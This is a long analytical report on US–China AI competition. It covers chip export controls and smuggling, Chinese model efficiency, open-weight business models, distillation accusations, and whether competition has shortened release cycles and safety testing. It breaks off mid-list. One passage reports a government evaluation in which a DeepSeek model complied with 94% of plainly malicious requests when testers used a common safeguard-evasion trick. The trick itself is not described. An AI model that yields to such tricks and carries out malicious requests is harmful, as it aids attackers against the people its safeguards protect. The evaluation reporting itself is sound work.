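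According to Epoch AI, indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its central estimate is higher because it allows for undetected smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) instead tracks the production and destination of chips, and finds that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would be around a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including their share of server and cooling power.

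Nanos and colleagues also point to a mismatch in trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Taiwan lists the first place a server goes, while China lists the place it was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. Ordinary servers can legally take that route, but the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, and only AI servers cost that much. These servers are unlikely to contain licensed H200s, because the January rule favours only exports sent from the United States. Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

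Individual cases are less clear. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented computing to Alibaba and others, which was generally legal. Grunewald reports that Nvidia found only about 86,000 of the chips when it audited Megaspeed in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. A Bangkok company reportedly received $2.5 billion of servers, which would need over 100 megawatts of power. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data centres. Chinese financing documents describe Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, although Moonshot disputes the documents.

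The November rule had some effect within weeks. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, according to Nanos and colleagues. They note that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

### China's countermeasures

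China has responded by restricting exports of minerals that other countries need. In December 2024, the day after the United States announced its controls on memory chips, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, after new American tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Rare earths are metals used in motors, weapons and chipmaking machines, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply.

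This gave China a strong bargaining position, because carmakers and weapons manufacturers need the magnets too. When the United States let Nvidia resume H20 sales that July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the decision as part of a deal over magnets.

In October 2025 China went much further, announcing licensing even for some foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. It would review applications case by case if the products were for making advanced chips. Ten days earlier, the United States had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The two governments soon agreed to suspend these measures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the American ownership rule until 9 November 2026, and China suspended its October measures until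 10 November 2026 but kept the April licences.

China has also discouraged its own companies from buying Nvidia's chips. Fortune (2025) reported that regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025, two weeks after H20 sales resumed, over concerns that the chip could be tracked and switched off remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had such a "backdoor". That September, regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China.

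The Institute for Progress offers two explanations for this. Beijing may want to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, or it may be refusing weak chips hoping to be offered better ones. In either case, Beijing is causing some of China's shortage itself, so American controls do not account for the whole compute gap.

### Evidence that the controls bind

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. At the Beijing summit in January 2026, Justin Lin of Alibaba said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. If that is typical, scarce chips slow Chinese developers because they can run fewer experiments and each new user leaves less compute for developing the next model.

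The delays that threatened Z.ai and Moonshot in November fit this account, since Moonshot depends partly on computing power abroad. But developers that are behind schedule have an obvious reason to blame chips, and the American campaign against distillation, which began to have an effect at about the same time, may also have contributed.

Chinese companies' purchases are more convincing evidence. These companies ordered two million H200 chips, which date from 2024, and some buyers apparently pay smugglers for restricted hardware. They would have little reason to do this if Huawei could sell them enough chips that were as good.

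Training on Chinese chips has also been difficult. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and had returned to Nvidia's for training. In 2025 Epoch AI described Chinese chips as prone to defects and divided among many developers, which makes large training runs harder. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which the December 2024 rule targets, to limit Huawei's output next.

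### Evidence that they fail or backfire

Chinese models trail American ones by six to nine months, less than one would expect from the difference in compute alone. The United States has 72% of the world's compute and China has 10%, so the American share is about 7.2 times as large, or 2.85 doublings. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, that is a lead of 17 months. The comparison is rough, since American developers use much of their compute to serve customers, but it suggests that Chinese developers get more from each chip or get help from elsewhere.

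Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is the best evidence that a developer can do without Nvidia altogether. Gul considers its all-Chinese hardware the most impressive thing about it. But the model doesn't show how many chips Meituan needed, how long training took or what the same run would have cost on Nvidia chips. A developer can train a good model on poor chips by using more of them and waiting longer, so the controls may still be slowing China without stopping it.

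Some argue that the controls could backfire in the longer term. Before the controls, Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI compute, and Chinese developers had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software. Now Huawei and its rival Cambricon have customers who can't easily go elsewhere, and whose money and bug reports help the two companies improve their products. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) links the controls to faster Chinese chip production. It also links chip scarcity to many of the techniques that Chinese developers have since shared publicly.

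But China's chip production might have accelerated without the controls. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that allowing H200 sales did not appear to have altered China's push for its own chips. This counts against both the claim that controls caused the push and Nvidia's argument that chip sales would keep China dependent on American technology.

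The argument also applies much better to some controls than to others. Banning Nvidia's chips increases demand for Huawei's. Controls on lithography machines and memory limit how many chips Huawei can make, although they also create an opportunity for Chinese toolmakers. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but think these limits make it unlikely to catch up with Nvidia.

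### What would tell the two apart

The 17 February deadline offers an unusually good test. If the Commerce Department refuses most licences, developers that rent many chips abroad will lose much of their compute, while those that train at home on Chinese chips will lose little. Because both groups face the same crackdown on distillation, chips are probably the reason if Moonshot slows down much more than Meituan. If both keep to their usual pace, either the controls don't constrain them or the chips are still getting through. The rent for an Nvidia chip inside China would help to distinguish these explanations, since a real shortage should push it well above the rent abroad.

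It will take longer to tell whether the controls have backfired. Good evidence would be Chinese developers continuing to choose Huawei's chips when they could freely buy Nvidia's, or buyers in other countries doing the same. Rising sales at Huawei wouldn't be enough evidence, because its customers have little choice. For the controls to backfire, Huawei would also have to produce far more compute than Somala and Bye project, which would require large amounts of Chinese-made memory and a way around the lithography machines China lacks.

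## How do Chinese developers stay close while spending less?

The American lead in compute looks large enough to put Chinese models about 17 months behind, but the best Chinese models trail by six to nine months. People usually credit efficient design, open publication, low prices or distillation for the eight to eleven months that Chinese developers make up. Efficient design accounts for much of the low cost. Published methods and distillation have more to do with how quickly Chinese developers catch up, while low prices are mostly a result of catching up cheaply.

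### Using a small part of a large model

DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, on any one token. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 61 layers, and each contains 384 small networks called experts, plus a shared expert that handles every token. In most layers, a token goes through three steps:

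1. A router, which is itself a small trained network, scores all 384 experts on how well they suit the token.
2. The six experts with the highest scores process the token. The other 378 do nothing.
3. The layer adds up the six results, weighted by score, together with the shared expert's result, and passes the total on.

DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that took

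6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

Using all 1.6 trillion parameters on every token would have taken about 33 times as much computation. The real saving is smaller, because a model that did this would be better than V4 Pro. The design doesn't save memory, because any expert may be needed next and the servers have to hold all of them. That takes about 800 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, while an H100 chip holds 80.

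DeepSeek also reduced the computation and memory needed for long documents. A standard model compares each new token with every earlier one, so after a million tokens, each new token requires a million comparisons in each layer. Some of V4 Pro's layers merge every four earlier tokens into one entry and then use only the 1,024 most relevant entries. Others merge every 128 tokens and use all of the roughly 7,800 resulting entries. At a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for earlier text.

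The clearest evidence of progress is the smaller V4 Flash, which uses 13 billion parameters per token. In DeepSeek's own tests, its base model beat the V3.2 base model on most benchmarks. By the same rule of thumb, Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain, a quarter less than the original V3.

Moonshot reports a similar gain. According to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), K3's scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times that of K2, so K3 needs roughly 40% of the compute K2 needs to reach the same level. If compute doubles every six months, that saving equals about eight months of compute growth.

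But this compares Moonshot with its own past. Efficiency alone would explain why China is so close only if Chinese developers were 2.5 to 3.6 times as efficient as American ones, and there is little sign of that. Google researchers were already using mixtures of experts in language models in 2017. Paul (2026) reports in *Amazon launches Ergo, a cost-effective open-weights AI model* that Amazon's new Ergo model activates 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters, and that Amazon estimates its base model is 19.6 times as efficient as K2's on code and 5.9 times as efficient on documents. The most important comparison is with the leading closed developers, but they publish too little for anyone to make it.

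### Why a follower gives its model away

Publishing lets Chinese developers use each other's work. DeepSeek introduced a memory-saving form of attention in 2024, and K3 uses a version of it. Moonshot showed in 2025 that a training method called Muon worked on large models, and DeepSeek used Muon for V4. The V4 report also describes two fixes for unstable training that DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand. A rival that reads the report can avoid some failed runs, which matters more to a company short of chips. But American developers can read the same papers, so publishing helps Chinese developers catch up with each other more than it helps them catch up with OpenAI.

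Giving away the weights is a separate decision. A company with the best model loses a lot by doing so, because customers who would have paid a high price can go elsewhere. The developer of the fifth-best model has less to lose, since few customers would pay a premium for it. Many will try the model, though, if they can run it on their own servers, adapt it to their own data and keep using it whatever happens to the developer.

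Open weights also let a developer use other companies' chips. Moonshot had so little compute after K3's launch that it stopped accepting new users, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). Any cloud company with enough hardware could serve the customers Moonshot turned away. Few customers could run K3 themselves, since Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 AI chips.

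### How open developers earn money

Until recently, a cloud company could download most Chinese models, sell access to them and pay the developer nothing. Moonshot changed this with K3. Its licence, quoted in Willison (2026), requires any company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. The limit applies to all of the group's revenue, so every large cloud company exceeds it.

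Moonshot asks for up to 30% of what these companies earn from K3, according to a Reuters report summarised in 凤凰网's *跟进Kimi K3分成模式，消息称阿里巴巴拟向开源模型大客户收费* (2026). The American cloud company DigitalOcean has confirmed a commercial agreement with Moonshot. By the end of August, Moonshot was also in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026).

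K3 costs $15 per million output tokens. Moonshot would receive $4.50 of that at the full 30% share, without running any chips itself. DeepSeek was charging $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro on its own servers.

It is less clear whether Chinese developers are starting to close their best models. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* describes how Alibaba tried this by offering the most advanced version of Qwen only on its own cloud. But in August Alibaba promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, then its strongest model, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026). Four days later, Reuters reported that Alibaba planned to ask large users of its next open model for a share of revenue. So far, the trend is more towards charging for open models than towards withholding them. That could change if a Chinese model took the lead, because its developer would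 have much more to lose by giving it away.

The drawback of charging cloud companies a share of revenue is that a government can forbid the contract and the regular payments to a Chinese company. A cloud company that downloads free weights needs no relationship with the developer.

### How widely people use them

Chinese models are now the usual starting point for people who adapt open models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a count in which Qwen's share of new adaptations rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Downloads were split much more evenly, with about 17% going to Chinese developers' new open models and 15.8% to American developers' in the year to August 2025, according to a study by researchers at MIT and Hugging Face.

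Neither the number of adaptations nor the number of downloads measures how much a model is used. A student's experiment and a version that serves a million customers each count as one adaptation. One company may download a model once and run it for a year, while another's software downloads a new copy every night. But the counts do include serious users. Nvidia, the search company Perplexity and Stanford University all use Qwen in some of their work, according to The Star's *China steals a march on US in tech title race* (2025).

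Gul's figures for Xiaomi and Meituan come from OpenRouter, which measures use. Its customers are mostly developers who want to switch easily between models, so they probably care more about price than the average business does. OpenRouter also counts tokens, which overstates the commercial importance of cheap models. If a model handles 20% of tokens at $1 per million and the rest cost $10 per million, it receives only 2.4% of the money. A model that writes long answers, or is free for a month, also gains share without being any better.

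### What a solved task costs

At list prices, a job that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 costs:

| Model | Weights | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $2.40 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $0.90 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | $0.60 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Open (promised) | $0.52 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April price) | Open | $0.42 |
| Amazon Ergo | Open | $0.26 |

The Chinese models are much cheaper than Anthropic's best, but K3 costs 50% more than OpenAI's everyday model. Competition between hosts hadn't lowered K3's price soon after the weights came out, when Willison found seven companies offering it through OpenRouter, mostly at Moonshot's own price.

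These comparisons are valid only if every model uses the same number of tokens and does the job equally well. CAISI instead measured the cost of running V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on tasks that both solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and the results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

One reason for the wide range is that the two price lists have different shapes. V4 Pro cost $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $3.48 per million of output, compared with $0.75 and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. Input that the service has already processed, called cached input, cost 1.45 cents per million on V4 Pro and 7.5 cents on GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro's compact memory for earlier text probably helps DeepSeek charge so little for it. With made-up token counts, the difference looks like this:

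| Job | New input | Cached input | Output | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a hard equation | 1,000 | 0 | 30,000 | $0.11 | $0.14 |
| Summarise a long file | 200,000 | 0 | 2,000 | $0.35 | $0.16 |
| Fix a program in many steps | 50,000 | 2 million | 20,000 | $0.19 | $0.28 |

V4 Pro is cheaper for the first and third jobs but costs more than twice as much for the second. The models also use different numbers of tokens. A model with half the price per token that writes three times as many tokens costs 50% more.

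The other missing factor is failure. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, and the user can tell when it has succeeded, then

average cost per solved task = cost per attempt / p.

A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $2 per solved task, more than one that costs $1.80 per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time. CAISI's comparison leaves out the cost of failed attempts because it includes only tasks that both models solved. CAISI also compared V4 Pro with an American model of similar ability, GPT-5.4 mini, which was the only one that wasn't much worse or much more expensive per token. V4 Pro was good value for its level, but the comparison doesn't show that it did a frontier model's work for less.

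### Amazon's reply

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Its weights are free to download, modify and use commercially, and The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) describes it as an American alternative to Chinese models. Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Thinking Machines also offer open-weight models, but Ergo outscored theirs on all seven coding benchmarks that Amazon (2026) reports.

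Ergo's standing against the best Chinese model depends on who wrote the test. Amazon published scores on 12 tests for Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's October release. Ergo led on all three of Amazon's internal tests, while K3.1 Pro led on eight of the nine public ones. Amazon keeps its internal tasks out of training, which makes them harder to game, but it drew them from its own businesses.

On one internal coding test, Ergo solved 65.4% of tasks at an average cost of $1.41 per attempt, and K3.1 Pro solved 58.6% at $1.58. Ergo cost 11% less per attempt. Because it also solved more tasks, its cost per solved task (average cost divided by success rate) was 20% lower, at $2.16 compared with $2.70.

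Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3% of the same tasks at about ten times Ergo's cost, or roughly $14 each. It therefore costs about $13 more per task and fails 20 fewer times in every 100. The extra spending comes to

$12.69 / 0.199 ≈ $64 per failure avoided.

Opus is the cheaper choice if a failure costs the customer more than $64, perhaps an hour of a programmer's time, but Ergo is cheaper if software can detect the failure and try again.

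How much ability a buyer gives up by choosing a cheaper model depends on the task. On Amazon's test of very long tasks, Fable 5.2 solved 72.6%, Ergo 20.5% and K3.1 Pro 13.1%. On DeepSWE, a public programming benchmark with shorter tasks, K3.1 Pro beat Fable, 77.9% to 75.2%. A business that needs only the shorter kind of work has good reason to buy the cheap model. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist quoted by DW, claims that for 98% of customers a difference of 1% to 2% isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more. That is a less useful way to think about price, because the difference in ability can be far more than 2%, and K3's price was about a third of that of Anthropic's comparable model, according to 中财网's *阿里巴巴Qwen3开源AI将向大用户收取收入分成* (2026).

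### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, developers send questions to a strong "teacher" model, keep its best answers and train a "student" model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a typical case from the review, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train a Qwen model further.

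That is a tiny amount of data compared with the trillions of tokens in pretraining. It can help because the student model has already learned a good deal of mathematics and programming. Training on the examples helps it apply what it has learned, for instance by breaking a problem into steps and checking the result.

Developers can transfer more when they control the teacher. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding, then combined them in V4 by distillation. V4 wrote its own answers, and at every token the training reduced

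Σ p_S log(p_S / p_T),

summed over all possible next tokens, where p_S is the student's probability for a token and p_T the teacher's. The sum is zero when the two agree completely. A student trained this way can learn that the teacher thought one word 60% likely and another 30%. Someone who buys answers from a closed model normally sees only the word it chose.

Distillation can't copy everything a leading model can do. Sunny Cheung, an analyst quoted in TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*, thinks right answers are fairly easy to teach but the reasoning behind them is much harder. Closed developers may also hide a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. Distillation doesn't remove the need for computing power either, and DeepSeek still had to pretrain V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens. A follower also can't distil a model that only its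 developer can use.

### The accusations

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes companies sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers and using resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional bans. The agencies put the total at billions of tokens over millions of requests, and call distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models.

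Some of the details don't fit that conclusion well. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1. At least eight of them came out after R1, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released seven months later. Those eight could have helped only with later updates to V3 and R1. The original R1, which set off the stock market panic, must have relied on older models if it relied on American models at all.

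The agencies also accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar accusation earlier. But Fable 5 had been out for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3. That is long enough to collect answers and add a round of training, but probably too short for those answers to have shaped the pretraining of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

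The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weakness in cybersecurity supports the accusation. K3 averaged 32% on a test of writing software exploits, compared with 76% for the leading American models. Anthropic's safeguards block requests for exploits, so a model trained on Claude's outputs would have seen few of them. This is some evidence, but K3 was also far behind on the hardest FrontierMath problems, and Anthropic doesn't block mathematics, so K3 may just be weaker at the hardest tasks of every kind.

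Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese officials were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no specific commitments. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. Fudan University presents the American campaign as a sign of unease about China's progress, especially its open models.

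*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models. Sequoia Capital adds that some Western developers, such as Thinking Machines, use Chinese models as teachers when training their own. Developers that publish their weights generally invite this kind of use, whereas Chinese companies are accused of evading bans and breaking terms of service.

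### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Nobody has published a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

The volume of data also doesn't show how much a developer gains by training on another model's output. Ten billion tokens of output from Fable 5.2 would cost $400,000 at list price and equal only 0.03% of the tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain V4 Pro. But a worked solution to a hard problem can teach a model much more than an ordinary web page of the same length, and the developer of the model that wrote the solution may have spent billions to make it possible.

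R1-Zero is evidence that a Chinese developer can make large gains without distilling another model. Its mathematics score rose sharply through reinforcement learning alone, although its base model may have learned from some American models' answers on the web. Distillation probably saves the most time late in training, when a developer already has a good base model and wants it to work as a programmer or an agent. It is much less likely to explain how Chinese developers built such strong base models.

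### What copying does to the leader's reward

Suppose a company spends $6 billion on a model that earns $1 billion a month until a similar, cheaper one appears, and $0.2 billion a month after that. If customers replace the model after 12 months and the follower takes L months to catch up, the leader earns, in billions,

L + 0.2 × (12 − L).

With no follower, the leader earns $12 billion and makes a profit of $6 billion. If a follower arrives after six months, the profit falls to $1.2 billion. The leader breaks even if the follower arrives after four and a half months, and loses $0.4 billion if it arrives after four. Distillation shortens the follower's delay, and low prices reduce what the leader can earn once the follower arrives.

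Copying could therefore weaken the race. In Gan's model, competing labs devote a much smaller share of their compute to capability research when the prize is smaller. But a leader can also respond to copying by releasing its next model sooner, before rivals match the current one.

So far the rewards have shrunk less than the example suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI both cut the price of their best models by a fifth in November, four months after K3 came out, but they were also competing with each other. Cloud companies still couldn't supply all the computing their customers wanted. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers pointed out that followers that rely too heavily on distillation may come to depend on the leaders for every breakthrough.

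## Does competition speed up releases and shorten safety testing?

Developers release models far more often than they did in 2023, and they have tested at least some of them for less time. It is less clear that competition is the cause. In the best-documented cases, a competitor's launch moved a release by days or weeks at most. The faster improvement of the models has plausible causes other than competition, including better training methods and AI that helps with research.

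### Are releases more frequent?

Epoch AI publishes a dated list, running to 13 August 2026, of the models it has scored. The table shows the number of days on which each developer released at least one of these models.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to 13 August | 2026 at a full-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Google | 2 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 10 |
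| DeepSeek | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Alibaba | 3 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 15 |

The total for the five rose from 12 in 2023 to 37 in 2025, and was on pace for about 50 in 2026. Nearly all of the latest increase came from Anthropic and Alibaba. The list omits models that Epoch AI hasn't scored, such as the first Claude, and a small update counts as much as a new generation.

A stricter count includes only the days on which a model set a new record on Epoch AI's index. GPT-4 set one in March 2023, and no other model did so that year. There were six in 2024, seven in 2025 and four by mid-August 2026. Records have come at a steady rate of between six and seven a year since 2024, and most of the extra releases are updates, cheaper versions and models that trail the leader.

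The models have also improved faster. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models that led the field at release, starting with o1 in September 2024, rises by 14 index points a year, compared with six for leading non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that several things changed within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation spent on each answer. One of its four measures, based on a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

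OpenAI's pretraining results show a sharper and much later change. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, averaged over N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(actual token).

Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined loss on OpenAI's own code, which had been kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) found that this loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the loss was calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives to the right token was rising by about 2% a year and is now rising by about 17%.

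Those figures come from one company and one kind of text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded with Anthropic's own loss curve but noted that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning.

### Did rivals change the dates?

The case people cite most is OpenAI's response to DeepSeek's R1, but R1 hardly changed the release date of OpenAI's o3-mini. On 17 January 2025, Sam Altman said o3-mini was about two weeks away. R1 came out on 20 January, and a week later Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January. R1 had a clearer effect on how much of o3-mini's reasoning users could see. OpenAI began showing a fuller version in February, and Altman credited R1 with prompting the change.

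The evidence that competition sped up a release is stronger in the case of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025. In early December Altman declared a "code red" and postponed advertising and other projects so that staff could focus on ChatGPT. The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved GPT-5.2 forward from later in the month, and The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve it. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, 28 days after GPT-5.1, which had come out 98 days after GPT-5. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped but wasn't why the model came out that week. The press reports and Simo's account could both be right, because ten days is too short to train a model like GPT-5.2, but OpenAI could have shortened the time it spent refining it.

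OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The companies may have been watching each other, but the shared date could also be a coincidence. Epoch AI's list for 2026 has six release days for OpenAI and seven for Anthropic, spread over about 161 weekdays. If the companies had picked their days at random, the chance of at least one match would have been roughly one in four.

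In China, three notable releases followed Kimi K3 within four weeks: a new version of DeepSeek V4 Flash after 15 days, Qwen3.8-Max after 17 and the official V4 Pro after 28. DeepSeek reportedly wanted to regain ground from domestic rivals, which would give it a motive to release quickly. But only evidence of an earlier schedule could show that K3 changed it.

OpenAI lost first place on Epoch AI's index five times between February 2024 and June 2026. It regained the lead after 40, 84, 16 and 23 days the first four times, but still hadn't regained it 65 days after Fable 5 took the lead on 9 June 2026. The 16-day and 23-day recoveries, both in 2025, would look like reactions to rivals whether or not they were, because OpenAI released models on ten days that year. If those days had been evenly spaced, the average wait from a random day to the next release would have been only 18 days.

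### Better methods and AI-assisted research

Competition can bring a release date forward, but it doesn't fully explain a doubling in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's faster trend starts with o1, four months before R1 shocked the industry. The obvious cause is the new training method, though competition helped fund it and gave other developers a reason to copy it quickly.

AI's contribution to research may also have sped up releases in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much Anthropic's own models speed up its research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research work.

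The blogger nostalgebraist replied in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that the public data have a simpler explanation. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up once, in 2024, and progress in Anthropic's sped up once, in late 2025, by a similar factor. If coding agents had caused Anthropic's speedup, it would be odd for it to look so much like OpenAI's, which happened before agents were any good. Perhaps Anthropic got large-scale reinforcement learning working a year later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI's scores are consistent with that explanation. Anthropic's top score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by about 22 a year from there to Fable 5.

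gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the drop in OpenAI's loss has a similarly ordinary explanation: the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits such a backlog. He also mentions a concern that the early figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens.

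METR saw internal evidence that its critics haven't seen, so its judgement deserves weight. But Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and outsiders can't check how well that evidence rules out a late start. Under both explanations, rivals affect the timing of launches more than the pace of progress.

### Has testing become shorter?

Competition appears to have sped up OpenAI's releases and shortened its safety testing in 2025. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, after long rounds of outside testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers now had days for work that had once taken months. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities had emerged only two months into testing. METR said the same month that it had relatively little time to test o3. OpenAI responded that automated tests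 had made the process more efficient. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted the reports of shorter reviews as OpenAI announced rules that rely more on automated testing.

More frequent releases make shorter tests hard to avoid. If every release got six months of testing, a company with ten release days a year would have about five models in testing at any time. An update that changes little may not need six months. The danger is that small updates add up, or that a model has an ability that automated tests weren't designed to find.

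Some developers have also been slow to publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what they found. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, although the model had set a record on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model. GPT-4.1's score on the Epoch AI index, five points below o1's, supports that claim. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card the following month.

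When a model's card comes out late, customers and outside researchers use the model for weeks before they can judge the developer's evidence. The delay doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor.

Chinese developers have generally disclosed less about dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek's original R1 paper explained the training method in detail but contained little about misuse. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gave DeepSeek and Z.ai failing grades for safety, while Anthropic got the best mark, a C+. These grades partly reflect how much each company publishes, whereas CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek tested behaviour directly. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

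Chinese regulators review public chatbots before launch, so developers there can't skip testing. The review focuses on what a model says, especially about politics, and much less on whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Differences in testing between the countries may therefore have as much to do with regulation as with competition.

There is an economic reason to expect too little safety work everywhere. Trout points out that safety research has high upfront costs and that much of the benefit goes to competitors. For example, a company that invents a better test pays the full cost of developing it, even though everyone can use it.

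### What the safety frameworks allow

Leading developers have written policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a model with "High" capability before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, the company must have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject.

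OpenAI's founding charter of 2018 went further than this. It warned of a competitive race without time for adequate precautions, and promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, instead describes what happens if a less careful rival gets ahead. If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". It would first have to:

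- confirm that the risks in the world had really changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm;
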